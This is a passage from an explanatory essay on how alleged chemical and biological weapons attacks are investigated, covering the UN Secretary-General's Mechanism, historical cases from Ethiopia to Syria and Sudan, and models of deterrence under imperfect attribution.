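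Any UN member can report an alleged attack to the Secretary-General. The report should include whatever the government knows about the place, the weather, the weapon, the victims and their symptoms. A state can also ask for an investigation to clear its name. Armenia did so in 1992, after Azerbaijan accused it of using chemical weapons, and the investigators found no evidence that anyone had used them. The Secretary-General judges whether the information is sufficient, conclusive and credible. He or she can open an inquiry without the Security Council's permission, so none of the Council's five permanent members can veto it.

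Under the guidelines, the Secretary-General should decide within 24 hours whether to send a team, and the team should leave within another 48, in both cases "if possible". In 2013 the team for Syria took five months. The Secretary-General may decline to send anyone if the report remains unconvincing, if too much time has passed or if the team would not have safe access, but should explain the decision. If investigators cannot enter a country, they may look for evidence across the border.

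The Mechanism has no permanent investigators. Governments nominate experts and laboratories, and UNODA keeps the list. In November 2024, according to Jakob and colleagues, it contained 129 expert consultants who advise the Secretary-General, 638 qualified experts who can go to the site, and 92 laboratories. UNODA keeps the names confidential but publishes regional totals. Western European and similar states had nominated 47 of the laboratories, while Latin American and Caribbean states had nominated one. An accused government outside the West could use this imbalance to dismiss an unwelcome result.

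The team also needs the consent of the country it wants to enter. Under the United Nations guidelines, states should grant rapid access and should not refuse an investigation, but the Secretary-General has no power to force them. A government that agrees should preserve the site, identify victims and witnesses, and let samples leave without a customs inspection. It may send an observer and is entitled to duplicates of the samples, so it can check the analysis. Even with the host's cooperation, an investigation may be inconclusive. Mozambique asked for one in 1992 after accusing the rebel movement RENAMO of a chemical attack, but the team could not confirm that the attack had taken place.

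The rules on samples address many of the weaknesses in the yellow rain evidence. Samples are most valuable if team members collect them and keep custody of them throughout. The team records exactly where it took each sample, gives the sample a code and seals it. It also takes control samples from uncontaminated ground and from people or animals that it believes had no contact with the agent. Some of these go to the laboratories with the suspect samples, and the analysts do not know which are which. If a laboratory reports nerve agent in clean soil, the team knows something has gone wrong.

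A UN official or team member should travel with the samples if possible, and the laboratory must confirm that the seals are intact before opening them. Two laboratories analyse the samples, and a third joins if their results are inconclusive or contradictory. The yellow rain samples from Laos and Cambodia could not have met the rule on collection, since the UN team never reached either country.

In its report, the team says how far the evidence supports the allegation and may estimate the probability that the attack took place. Members who disagree can record their own opinions. The conclusion can therefore be much less definite than a verdict, which is sensible when the evidence is mixed but also leaves an accused government room to dispute the findings.

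The General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to "ascertain the facts of the matter", without requiring or forbidding investigators to name the attacker. Under the guidelines, the team should report any information about the weapon's origin, and laboratories should report impurities that might reveal it. Jakob and colleagues conclude that the general mandate at least implicitly allows attribution, but that how much a particular mission can attribute depends on the request, the circumstances and the politics. The guidelines contain no procedure for deciding whether a government is responsible for what the attackers did. A mission can therefore confirm an attack and leave other states to say who was behind it.

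Cassin's committee had wanted most of the same things: neutral experts, lists prepared in advance and analysis in uninvolved countries. But the League's plan relied on diplomats already in the country, who might have reached a gassed trench the same day, while a UN team has to assemble abroad and negotiate its entry. The UN procedure is somewhat slower but controls the evidence much more strictly. It is also weaker on access, which the League's specialists wanted states to promise in the treaty itself and the UN experts could only recommend.

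The League's procedure would have ended with a declaration by a permanent body, whereas a UN investigation ends with a report to all member states, which decide for themselves what to conclude from it. The experts can at least state their findings without needing anyone's vote first.

### The dispute over who may investigate

Since 1997 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has investigated most alleged chemical attacks. The Biological Weapons Convention has no such organisation. *Secretary-General's Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons*, from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), describes the Mechanism as the only international means of investigating an alleged biological attack. By the end of 2024 nobody had used it for that purpose.

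Such a case would be harder than any the Mechanism has handled. Bacteria, viruses and toxins occur in nature, so finding one in a patient does not show that someone released it. Investigators have to look for anomalies, such as a disease in an unusual season or region, or in an age group it rarely affects. Even signs of genetic engineering could be the result of a laboratory accident rather than an attack. New methods can detect more, but they do not always produce evidence that convinces governments. Specialists who met at Switzerland's Spiez Laboratory warned against relying on some automated tests because outsiders cannot see how the equipment reaches its result.

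Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have other ways to pursue a complaint, but these depend on the states in dispute. They can call a consultative meeting, as Cuba did in 1997 when it accused the United States of spreading a crop pest. Russia called one in 2022, accusing the United States and Ukraine of biological weapons activities, but Jakob and colleagues find no credible evidence for the charge. Neither meeting reached a definite conclusion, because all the participants, including the accuser and the accused, would have had to agree on it. Cassin's committee had left this problem unsolved in 1932. A party can also complain to the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto an investigation.

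In 2020 Russia proposed in the General Assembly's disarmament committee that states deal with alleged biological attacks only under the Convention. This would have given the Council a role and sidelined the Mechanism. The draft also called for a review of the guidelines, which Russia considered outdated. The committee rejected the draft by 67 votes to 31, with 63 abstentions. Iran voted for the draft as a whole but against the paragraph on the Council, where it thought Western countries had too much influence. Russia left the Council out of its drafts in 2021 and 2022 and asked only for the review. The committee rejected both drafts, the second by 65 votes to 30, with 77 abstentions.

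At meetings of the Convention's parties, Russia also proposed that government experts write separate rules for investigations through the Council. In 2023 and 2024 it kept arguing for its proposals, with support from 13 other states. Some non-aligned countries have their own reason to play down the Mechanism. They want a binding treaty on verification, and Jakob and colleagues interpret their position as a fear that a stronger Mechanism would make one less likely.

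Russia is right that the guidelines are old, since experts wrote them before modern genetic sequencing. But the UN updated the technical appendices in 2007 to cover biological investigations better, and the guidelines allow teams to adapt their methods. Several governments opposed a review because they thought it would undermine confidence in a procedure that already worked. Giving the Council control would be a much more serious change, because any permanent member, including Russia and the United States, could then block an inquiry into its own conduct. The number of abstentions suggests that many states are unwilling to take sides on this question.

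The Mechanism's readiness for a biological case has been tested only in exercises. Germany organised the first in 2014 and a second in two parts, in 2020 and 2022. The second ended with a simulated investigation in Berlin. Jakob and colleagues, whose work the German government partly funded, judge that the Mechanism could be used at any time. They also report that UNODA has not been able to train everyone on its list of experts, that experts keep leaving the list, and that it needs more people who can conduct interviews and deal with the media. A planned agreement with the police organisation INTERPOL was still unfinished in November 2024.

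UNODA still describes the Mechanism as a roster of people and laboratories, not a standing investigative body. A mission in 2026 would therefore depend on which experts their governments could release at short notice, and on the cooperation of the country where the outbreak began. The host government organised the exercises itself, so they could not test how a team would cope with the refusals that stopped the UN's experts in 1981 and 1982.

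## What happened when the chemical weapons ban was broken

Investigators have had far more chemical attacks to study than biological ones. Between 1935 and 2018, armies repeatedly used gas in wars in Ethiopia, China, Yemen, Iran and Iraq, and Syria. Credible evidence usually emerged during the war, but penalties came much later or not at all. The attacks mostly ended when the attacker won, withdrew or stopped fighting.

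### Italy in Ethiopia, 1935–36

Italy invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935. Both countries were parties to the Geneva Protocol, and neither seems to have reserved a right to retaliate. The earliest gas attack that Ethiopia listed took place on 22 December in the Takkaze valley, during an Ethiopian counter-offensive that cut some Italian supply lines. Emperor Haile Selassie complained to the League of Nations eight days later. Grip and Hart (2009) recount in *The use of chemical weapons in the 1935–36 Italo-Ethiopian War* that Italian aircraft began with tear gas and asphyxiating gas, then used bombs of mustard gas, which burns the skin, eyes and lungs, and later sprayed it from onboard tanks. Mustard gas was especially effective because Ethiopian soldiers wore light clothes and sandals or went barefoot.

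The League never sent investigators and relied instead on testimony from foreign doctors and reporters, which the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) later collected in *CB Disarmament Negotiations, 1920-1970* (1971). John Melly, who led the British Red Cross ambulance, reported that in three days his staff had treated about 150 people, many of them women and children, for severe mustard gas burns. On 8 April 1936, 108 days after the first attack, the British delegation circulated similar accounts from several medical teams.

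Some people disputed Ethiopia's reports of gas attacks. A Belgian officer who had advised the Ethiopian army said he had been at 70 or 80 bombardments on the Somali front without seeing one gas victim. The Italian Red Cross pointed out that Italian troops already held the town of Makale on the dates when they had supposedly gassed it. These objections weaken parts of the Ethiopian list of attacks, but they do not explain the burns that doctors from several countries treated elsewhere. Grip and Hart add that Italian forces sometimes forced captured medical staff to sign denials.

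Italy did not deny using gas. It claimed a right to punish Ethiopian atrocities, such as the torture and beheading of prisoners, and argued that the Protocol did not remove this right. A League committee rejected the argument, but the League Council, in its resolution of April 1936, only recalled that the Protocol bound both countries. The Italian government officially admitted the attacks in 1996.

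Italy was already under economic sanctions for invading Ethiopia when the gas attacks began. Fifty League members had banned arms exports to it by mid-December 1935, and their list of banned goods included mustard gas. But the sanctions did not cover oil, and Italian troopships continued to use the Suez Canal. Britain and France, the League's strongest members, saw Italy as a possible ally against Germany. Italian troops took Addis Ababa on 5 May 1936, and in July the League's members agreed to lift the sanctions.

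The last attacks reported during the war took place in April 1936, when Italy was close to victory. The historian Matteo Dominioni has since documented another in 1939, on people sheltering in a cave at Zeret. Haile Selassie told the League that there were tens of thousands of mustard gas victims. A Soviet estimate attributes 15,000 of 50,000 Ethiopian casualties to chemical weapons, but Grip and Hart doubt that anyone will ever establish accurate numbers. They think mustard gas played an important part in turning the fighting in Italy's favour. SIPRI's *The Rise of CB Weapons* (1971) concludes more cautiously that gas probably shortened the war without changing its outcome.

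### Japan in China, 1937–45

Japan had signed the Protocol but not ratified it, so China had to appeal to the accepted customs of war. A postwar US Army survey lists alleged gas attacks from 18 July 1937, less than two weeks after full-scale fighting began. China complained to the League in October and supplied evidence from Red Cross and League health officials.

The League Council did even less than it had done for Ethiopia. In May 1938 it restated that international law condemned toxic gas and asked governments for information. In September China requested a commission of neutral observers, but the Council only invited governments with diplomats in China to look into cases "so far as this may prove practicable". The British delegate called the evidence diverse and conflicting. The League never published a finding of its own.

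In October 1941, more than four years after the first reported attack, an American officer investigated one in detail. Chinese troops had recaptured Ichang, a city on the Yangtze, and were advancing on the hills beyond it. Japanese guns and aircraft covered the troops and the low ground behind them with a mixture of mustard gas and lewisite, both of which blister the skin. The gas also hit the Chinese reserves. When the troops gave up their attack, they had to cross heavily gassed parts of that ground to avoid machine-gun fire. They had no masks and were barefoot or in straw sandals. The attack reportedly caused 1,600 gas casualties, of whom 600 died.

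President Roosevelt publicly accused Japan of using gas on 5 June 1942 and threatened to answer in kind if it continued. But reports from China continued until November 1943, and the US Army's list runs to May 1945. The threat may have reduced the attacks, but it evidently did not end them. After the war, the Tokyo war crimes tribunal convicted nobody of using gas.

Japanese officers admitted under interrogation only to using irritants, which they considered lawful because these caused neither death nor permanent injury. Their army's training pamphlets undermine this defence. One from 1939 described how some Chinese soldiers exposed to "special smoke", an arsenic compound, bled from the nose and mouth and died of asphyxiation. According to another, troops had prepared about 18,000 candles of the smoke for an attack on a nine-kilometre front.

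No reliable casualty total exists. China claimed 889 gas incidents before 1939, and a Soviet writer estimated that gas caused up to a tenth of Chinese losses in several battles. Many of the dead were civilians. In one account, Japanese soldiers released gas into tunnels in May 1942 and killed some 800 people hiding there.

### Egypt in Yemen, 1963–67

Egypt sent about 50,000 troops to support the republican side in Yemen's civil war. In mid-1963 royalists began to report that Egyptian aircraft were dropping gas, but UN observers who investigated an early case found no proof. On 5 December 1966 the UN General Assembly voted 91 to none, with four abstentions, to call on all states to observe the principles of the Geneva Protocol. A month later, on 5 January 1967, the village of Kitaf suffered one of the worst attacks of the war.

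Saudi Arabia, which backed the royalists, complained to the UN in February and reported that a hospital across the border had admitted about 200 survivors, many of them coughing and bleeding from the nose and mouth. It said it would welcome a neutral investigator. The Secretary-General replied that Egypt had firmly denied the charge and that the UN's deliberative bodies were a better place to present it. SIPRI records no UN action on this or later complaints.

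The first strong independent evidence came from the ICRC in the summer of 1967, four years after the first reports. Its doctors had examined victims of a May attack on another village, Gahar, and a forensic institute in Bern found the doctors' observations consistent with poison gas. The ICRC publicly expressed alarm but did not name Egypt. SIPRI (1997) counts Egypt's use of gas in Yemen among the major cases since the First World War. An often quoted death toll of about 1,400 depends heavily on royalist and Saudi claims.

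Egypt was never punished. Reports of chemical attacks in Yemen ended in 1967, the year Egypt withdrew its troops after losing a war against Israel. Egypt had belonged to the Protocol since 1928, but Yemen did not join until 1971. Read strictly, the Protocol binds members only towards each other, so Egypt could have argued that the ban did not cover attacks on Yemenis. It denied the attacks instead, perhaps because few governments would have accepted that argument by then.

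### Iraq against Iran and the Kurds, 1983–88

Iran and Iraq were both parties to the Protocol (SIPRI, 1984). American intelligence later dated Iraq's first mustard gas attack to August 1983. Iran complained to the UN on 3 November and wrote another 15 letters before the Secretary-General sent four specialists in March 1984.

The United Nations' *Report of the specialists appointed by the Secretary-General* (1984) describes a six-day investigation in Iran. Iranian volunteers removed the fuse from an unexploded bomb so that the specialists could sample the liquid inside, which laboratories in Sweden and Switzerland both identified as mustard gas. A second sample contained tabun, a nerve agent that stops the body from controlling its muscles and breathing. The evidence for tabun was weaker because an Iranian soldier, not the specialists, had collected that sample. The specialists were asked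 to find out whether anyone had used chemical weapons, of what type and to what extent, but they were not asked to find out who had used them.

UN teams returned repeatedly, and the Security Council responded each time. The Permanent Mission of Iran to the United Nations' *Letter dated 30 July 2002 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i* (2002) lists most of the teams' reports and the Council's responses. Iran was a party to the war and argues its own case, but it quotes UN documents that anyone can check. The dates on the left show when the Council received the reports.

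| UN finding | Security Council response |
|---|---|
| 26 March 1984: aircraft bombs contained chemical weapons; no attacker named | 30 March: a statement condemns the use but names nobody |
| 24 April 1985: mustard gas injured Iranian soldiers in March | 25 April: members declare themselves "appalled" |
| 12 March 1986: Iraqi forces used chemical weapons against Iranian forces | 21 March: a statement condemns use by Iraqi forces |
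| 8 May 1987: Iraqi forces did so again and injured civilians; Iraqi soldiers also had gas injuries | 14 May: members express deep dismay at the findings |
| 25 April 1988: chemical weapons injured patients in Iran, many of them civilians | 9 May: Resolution 612 condemns the use and expects "both sides" to refrain |
| 20 July 1988: attacks on Iranians had become more intense and frequent | 26 August: Resolution 620 condemns the use and promises to consider measures if anyone uses chemical weapons in future |

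The Security Council usually took less than two weeks to answer, so slow fact-finding does not explain its weak response. In March 1986, 28 months after Iran's first complaint, it named Iraq's forces as the users of chemical weapons but imposed no penalty. Iraq called the use of these weapons a "secondary issue" and refused to let the early fact-finding missions into the country.

The worst single attack came on 16 March 1988 in Halabja, an Iraqi Kurdish town that Iranian troops had just captured. Iran reported some 5,000 dead and more than 7,000 injured, and later estimates start at about 3,200 deaths. The Secretary-General sent one doctor, who examined patients in Iran but had no military experts with him to establish who had dropped the bombs. Journalists Iran took to the town found bodies in the streets, and survivors told them that an Iraqi aircraft had attacked after Iraqi ground forces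 had left.

The United States condemned Iraq but said there were signs that Iran might have used chemical shells there too. Nobody has substantiated that claim. Specialists who investigated similar Iraqi accusations in July did not confirm that Iran had used chemical weapons. They found chemical injuries among Iraqi soldiers, but some of the grenades they were shown as evidence were rusty, and analysis of the liquid from one did not confirm any chemical agent. Resolution 612 appealed to "both sides" and so treated the two governments more equally than the UN's own evidence supported.

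Several governments restricted trade. On the day of the Security Council's first statement, the United States began requiring special licences for certain chemical exports to Iran and Iraq, and it urged others to follow. That May, SIPRI observed that reports of Iraqi attacks had dwindled but not stopped. Resolution 612 also called for strict export controls, according to *Iran-Iraq conflict; chemical weapons use condemned in Security Council* (1988), but by then Iraq could make large quantities of gas itself.

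The Council adopted Resolution 620 six days after a ceasefire took effect. According to UNODA, the Council decided to consider "appropriate and effective measures" immediately if anyone used chemical weapons again. Iraqi forces were attacking Kurdish villages with gas in those same days. American investigators concluded in 2004 that Iraqi forces had also used nerve agent against Shia rebels in March 1991. The Council did not punish Iraq for either use of chemical weapons.

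A 1991 American intelligence estimate put Iran's casualties from chemical weapons at more than 50,000, including the wounded. Individuals were punished only many years later. In 2005, a Dutch court convicted Frans van Anraat, who had sold Iraq an ingredient of mustard gas. Iraq hanged Ali Hassan al-Majid, the commander responsible for the attack on Halabja, in January 2010, almost 22 years after the attack.

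### Syria from 2013

Syria's government asked for an investigation in March 2013, after an attack at Khan al-Assal that it blamed on the rebels. UNODA's *Past UNSGM Investigations of the Secretary-General's Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use* lists the resulting mission as the most recent use of the mechanism. The team reached Damascus on 18 August. Three days later, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit the rebel-held suburbs of Ghouta, a short drive from the investigators' hotel.

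The UN inspectors entered the area on 26 August. On 16 September, 26 days after the attack, they reported clear and convincing evidence that sarin had been used. Their mandate did not allow them to say who had fired it, but they published the directions from which some rockets had come, and outside analysts used these to argue that government forces were responsible. French intelligence used videos to confirm at least 281 deaths, while the United States counted 1,429. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat also gives a figure of more than 1,400 in *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026).

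The United States threatened air strikes. Under a Russian-American agreement, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, which contractors destroyed outside the country. The threat achieved more than the Council's statements on Iraq had. But Syria hid part of its programme, and by April 2014 its helicopters were dropping chlorine. Chlorine also has civilian uses, so inspectors could not prevent these attacks by removing declared weapons.

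That month the OPCW created a Fact-Finding Mission to establish whether chemical attacks had occurred. It has confirmed or found likely about 20 attacks, but it could not name the perpetrators. In August 2015 the Security Council, with Russia's vote, therefore set up the UN-OPCW Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify who was responsible for attacks the mission had confirmed. In August 2016 the Mechanism blamed the Syrian government for a chlorine attack at Talmenes 28 months earlier. It eventually attributed four attacks to the government and two to the so-called Islamic State.

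One of the four was a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun that killed more than 80 people on 4 April 2017. The Joint Investigative Mechanism blamed the government in October, almost seven months later. Russia objected that the investigators had not visited the town and had relied on samples that others had collected. This was a real weakness, although laboratories had found a chemical signature in the samples that matched Syria's own sarin ingredients. Russia vetoed proposals to extend the investigation, and it ended in November 2017.

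Western governments then turned to the OPCW, where no country has a veto. In June 2018 its members voted 82 to 24 to let it identify those responsible, and it created the Investigation and Identification Team. The team names a perpetrator if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" the charge, a lower standard than a criminal court's. Its findings have been slow:

- Ltamenah, three attacks in March 2017: the team blamed the Syrian air force after about three years.
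- Saraqib, February 2018: it concluded after 38 months that a Syrian military helicopter had dropped at least one chlorine cylinder. Global Issues' *Nearly 8 years on, 'gaps, inconsistencies, discrepancies' remain over Syria chemical weapons* (2021) reports the UN's briefing on the case.
- Douma, April 2018: it blamed the air force for killing 43 people, after almost five years. Two former OPCW inspectors had disputed the earlier finding that chlorine was the likely weapon. The team examined claims that rebels had staged the attack and rejected them.
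- Marea, September 2015: it blamed the Islamic State for a mustard gas attack after more than eight years.
- Kafr Zeita, October 2016: it blamed the air force after more than nine years for releasing chlorine that injured 35 named people, according to The Brussels Times' *OPCW implicates Syrian air force as EU condemns chemical weapon attacks* (2026).

No international investigation has formally named the attacker at Ghouta, the deadliest case, because the attack happened before Syria joined the Convention and before the later bodies received their mandates. More evidence has appeared since President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. In May 2026 OPCW inspectors found undeclared munitions that resembled those used at Ghouta, Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, according to *Zahlreiche Chemiewaffenbestände in Syrien entdeckt* on the Swiss news site cash.ch. The new government says it has arrested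 18 people in connection with the old programme.

Some penalties came quickly. American missiles hit a Syrian airbase three days after the Khan Shaykhun attack, and the United States, Britain and France struck three sites a week after Douma. The Security Council authorised neither action. The OPCW's members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, more than seven years after Ghouta, and the EU imposed sanctions on officials and scientists. The OPCW has not attributed any attack after Douma to the government. The air strikes may have helped stop the attacks, but Assad's forces had also won the battle for the Damascus suburbs by then and had less use for gas.

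Syria's chemical arsenal has still not been completely destroyed. In August 2026 inspectors verified the destruction of 42 empty aerial bombs, the first such step since 2014, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* (2026). Nineteen of the 26 questions the OPCW had raised about Syria's declaration remained open.

### Official findings on Ukraine and Sudan

In May 2024 the United States formally accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, and tear gas as weapons in Ukraine. Russia denies the charge. That November the OPCW reported that samples from a Ukrainian trench contained CS, a tear gas that the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids in warfare, but it did not say who had used it.

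The case against Sudan has advanced less at the OPCW. The United States determined in April 2025 that Sudan's army had used chemical weapons in 2024 during its war with the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces, and announced the finding in May. A first set of sanctions stopped most American aid and arms sales, and a second took effect in June 2026 (The National, *US demands immediate inspections of Sudan's chemical weapons and warns of consequences*, 2026). Sudan denies the charge and has set up its own committee to investigate, but the United States does not accept this as a substitute for international inspectors.

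In November 2026 the OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, said nobody had yet given her staff detailed information. The National's *Sudan shunned by anti-chemical weapons body amid scrutiny of army attacks* (2026) reports that the African group left Sudan off its new list for the OPCW's Executive Council. allAfrica's *Sudan Loses OPCW Council Seat Amid Chemical Weapons Allegations* (2026) reports that Britain told the same meeting the attacks would be a grave threat to the region "if substantiated". Sudan has therefore suffered penalties and a diplomatic setback without an international finding against it.

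### Why the major powers held back in the Second World War

The main belligerents began the Second World War with modest gas stocks. By its end, according to SIPRI, they held considerably more gas than armies had used in all of the First. They released almost none of it against one another. In September 1939, a Polish mustard gas mine at a bridge near Jaslo injured 14 German soldiers, one or two of whom died. German authorities reportedly admitted in 1942 that their own troops had used gas twice by mistake. Germany's leaders clearly had no moral objection to killing with gas, since Germany murdered people with it on a vast scale in its death camps.

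Fear of retaliation with the same kind of weapon is the most familiar explanation for this restraint. Churchill announced in May 1942 that Britain would gas German cities if Germany used gas against the Soviet Union, and Roosevelt made a similar threat in 1943. Germany had large stocks of the nerve agent tabun, and the Allies had no nerve agents. But in 1943 the chemist Otto Ambros told Hitler that the Allies could probably make tabun too. He was wrong, but his advice gave Hitler a reason to expect the Allies to retaliate with it.

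Italy's conduct also fits this explanation. It had dropped more than 4,000 mustard gas bombs on Ethiopia, according to an American intelligence bulletin that Grip and Hart cite. British troops later captured 96 drums of a suspected blister agent near Benghazi, but Italy did not use gas against Britain, which could have retaliated. Japan used gas for years against the Chinese but hardly ever against the Americans.

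Fear of reprisal explains other decisions less well. In 1940 Britain planned to spray mustard gas on German troops if they landed on its beaches, although Germany could have retaliated with gas. By 1945 Japan could do little to retaliate against the United States. General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, suggested using gas against the last Japanese strongholds, but the United States did not do so.

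Richard Price, a political scientist, argues in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that the norm against gas mattered as well. Governments also feared retaliation for bombing cities, but they bombed them anyway. In his view, decades of treaties and public condemnation had set gas apart from other weapons, so a government had to justify using it first. He adds that Europeans applied the norm mainly to wars between "civilised" nations. Italy's letters to the League support this, because in them Italy justified gas as a punishment for acts that would be "inconceivable in civilized countries".

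Price's theory is hard to separate from fear of reprisal as an explanation, because the peoples whom Europeans excluded from the norm usually had no gas to retaliate with. The American decision not to use gas against Japan in 1945 supports Price more clearly, though Japan surrendered before the planned invasion, when gas would have been most tempting.

In *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), Jeffrey Legro, another political scientist, compares gas with submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of civilians. The rules on submarines were at least as clear as the Geneva Protocol, but a German submarine sank the liner *Athenia* the day Britain entered the war. Retaliation was possible in all three cases. Legro attributes the different outcomes to what each service had trained and equipped itself to do. Many army officers disliked gas because it depended on the weather and contaminated ground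 that their own troops had to cross. They prepared for it poorly, which made it an unattractive option when politicians asked about it. When Churchill asked in July 1944, his military chiefs advised against it.

The Japanese army is difficult for Legro's account to explain. SIPRI says its commanders accepted gas "without much enthusiasm", yet they used it in China for years. An army's reluctance may also depend on its enemy, since gas achieves much less against troops with masks and protective clothing. Fear of reprisal therefore seems to best explain which enemies were spared. Legro's account helps to explain why armies were so slow to propose gas even in desperate situations, and Price's account helps to explain why they treated its use as a special decision at all.

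### The problem of attacks that never happened

Historians can count the gas attacks that took place, but not those that governments considered and abandoned. A year without gas attacks may mean that deterrence worked or that no army wanted to use gas. The five wars described here therefore cannot show how often the Protocol succeeded, and a list of known violations makes it look weaker than it may have been.

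Surviving documents can show why a government held back. Churchill's advisers, for example, wrote that they feared German retaliation. Comparing how one government treated different enemies can also help, as with Italy in Ethiopia and North Africa. Iraq's conduct in early 1991 allows a particularly close comparison. It had chemical shells and missile warheads but did not fire them at the American-led coalition, which had warned it of severe consequences. Within weeks it used nerve agent on its own rebels. Coalition bombing had also disrupted Iraq's supply lines, so fear may not have been the only reason it held back against the coalition.

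In these comparisons, governments did not use gas against enemies who could retaliate hard and soon. None of them seems to have held back because it expected investigators to expose it. But many armies have fought opponents who could not retaliate and still used no gas, so an enemy's weakness did not make a gas attack inevitable.

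## When the prospect of being caught deters

An inquiry into a gas attack only establishes facts. The prospect of an inquiry deters a government from attacking only if the government expects that someone will find those facts, believe them and punish it.

This is how deterrence by punishment works: it discourages an act by making the expected cost to the violator exceed the gain. A use-only ban depends heavily on it, because the ban leaves the violator in possession of the weapon. The argument that punishment will deter has five premises:

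1. Someone will notice the breach.
2. Investigators will identify who committed it.
3. Other governments, or a court, will then impose a penalty.
4. The penalty will exceed the gain.
5. The violator will weigh all this before acting.

### The arithmetic of a threat

A single condition combines the premises. Let *d* be the chance that someone detects the breach, *a* the chance that investigators then attribute it to the right party, and *f* the chance that others follow through with a penalty. *S* is the size of the penalty and *B* is the violator's gain, in the same units. A violator who weighs the odds will hold back if

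*d* × *a* × *f* × *S* > *B*

Suppose that everyone knows about an attack (*d* = 0.9), the culprit is in dispute (*a* = 0.5) and other governments are reluctant to act (*f* = 0.3). This situation is familiar, though the figures are invented. The chance of punishment is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.135, so the penalty must exceed 7.4 times the gain to deter the attack. Perfect detection would reduce that multiple only to 6.7, whereas doubling the chance of follow-through to 0.6 would halve it to 3.7.

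Even this calculation overstates how well the threat deters, because it assumes that a state that obeys the rule is never penalised. Suppose such a state still has a 0.035 chance of being penalised by mistake. A breach then raises its risk to 0.135, an increase of only 0.1, so the penalty must exceed 10 times the gain to deter it. If the risk for a state that obeys were also 0.135, no penalty would deter a breach, because the state would run the same risk either way.

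Before the invasion of 2003, Iraq had gained little from giving up its forbidden weapons. According to *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe 2018), it had destroyed virtually all of them, most soon after the 1991 war. But it had also obstructed inspectors and filed false declarations, so the United States and Britain believed that it still had large stocks.

### Breaches that nobody notices

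A careful attacker can try to make an attack look like an accident. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, cite Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's nuclear plant at Natanz for more than a year. The Iranians blamed faulty parts, bad engineering or sabotage by their own people. European security researchers eventually found the worm because it had spread to computers around the world.

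But secrecy limits what an attacker can achieve. A few extra centrifuge failures may not arouse suspicion, because centrifuges break down anyway, but hundreds of people with burned skin will. An attacker who wants to force a government to give in also has to let that government know it is under attack. Detection is therefore usually the easiest condition to meet for violations that cause great and sudden harm, although a deliberate outbreak of disease may pass for a natural one.

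Detection may be hardest for a ban on running an AI model. If a user runs an open-weight model on his own machine, asks it for a toxin and never makes the toxin, the chance of detection might be 0.05 or less. With the other figures unchanged, the penalty would have to exceed 133 times the gain. A law against the request might still help prosecutors once they had seized the computer for another reason, but it would deter few people who knew the odds.

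### When someone else may take the blame

Attackers can also make an attack look like someone else's. American officials say that Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq, three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel broke into Pentagon networks. Investigators first blamed Iraq, and the government sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from.

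Doubt about who carried out an attack can also prevent any response. In the early 2000s, hackers stole Army helicopter specifications and the plans of a NASA Mars orbiter from American military networks, in a breach later called Titan Rain. The United States did not retaliate, and Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* attributes this to the difficulty of identifying the attacker.

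Doubt about who attacked lowers the expected penalty. The usual reply is that a larger penalty can make up for some doubt. If the chance of correct attribution is one half, doubling the penalty restores its expected value. Baliga and colleagues, two economists and a political scientist, agree that doubt lowers the expected penalty, but they show that doubt also makes each attacker's risk depend on what the others do.

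Their model has one defender and several possible attackers. At most one attacker at a time has an opportunity to attack, and he decides whether to take it. The defender then receives a signal, such as the location of a server or the style of some malicious code. The signal may point to the right attacker or the wrong one, or be a false alarm. She may also receive no warning of a real attack. She gains from punishing an attacker but loses from punishing anyone innocent, so she retaliates only when she is sure enough that a particular attacker did it. Each attacker compares his gain from attacking with the *increase* in his risk of retaliation, the same subtraction as in the example of the innocent state.

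If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender will suspect him more and everyone else less after any attack. The others can then attack at lower risk, so they attack more often too. A defender who concentrates on one or two main rivals therefore encourages the rest to attack, and those attacks make the main rivals look less suspicious.

This connection explains how better detection can weaken deterrence. In one of the researchers' examples, which uses hypothetical figures, Iran is the defender, and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers. Iran retaliates against a country only if it is more than 75% sure that country attacked, and it misses a third of the attacks by each. Two-thirds of Israeli attacks and a third of Saudi attacks set off alarm A. Another third of Saudi attacks set off alarm B, and nothing else does. After alarm A, Iran is 76% sure that Israel is responsible,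 so it retaliates against Israel. After alarm B, it retaliates against Saudi Arabia. Under these threats, Israel takes 80% of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia takes half.

Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks that it used to miss, but those attacks set off alarm B. Because that alarm no longer proves Saudi guilt, Iran stops retaliating after it, and Saudi Arabia begins to attack at every opportunity. More of the A alarms now come from Saudi attacks, so Iran's confidence that Israel caused them falls below 75%, and it stops retaliating against Israel as well. Both countries now attack whenever they can, even though Iran detects every Israeli attack.

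In the model, better detection can weaken deterrence only if the newly detected attacks are especially hard to attribute. Improving detection without making attribution harder always strengthens deterrence, as does reducing false alarms. A public health network that reported more suspicious outbreaks but could not help trace them might run into Iran's problem.

Better evidence about the culprit can also weaken deterrence. If American analysts discover a piece of code that only North Korean hackers use, an attack that comes from a North Korean server but lacks that code will look less likely to be North Korean. The United States may then hesitate to retaliate when it once would have.

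In the model, a defender also does better if she can publicly commit to a retaliation policy in advance, but the best policy does not promise harsher retaliation after every attack. When the evidence is especially ambiguous, it may be best to promise less retaliation. *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, a magazine article by the same researchers, advises the United States to respond aggressively when it has the right information and to accept that it cannot deter every cyberattack.

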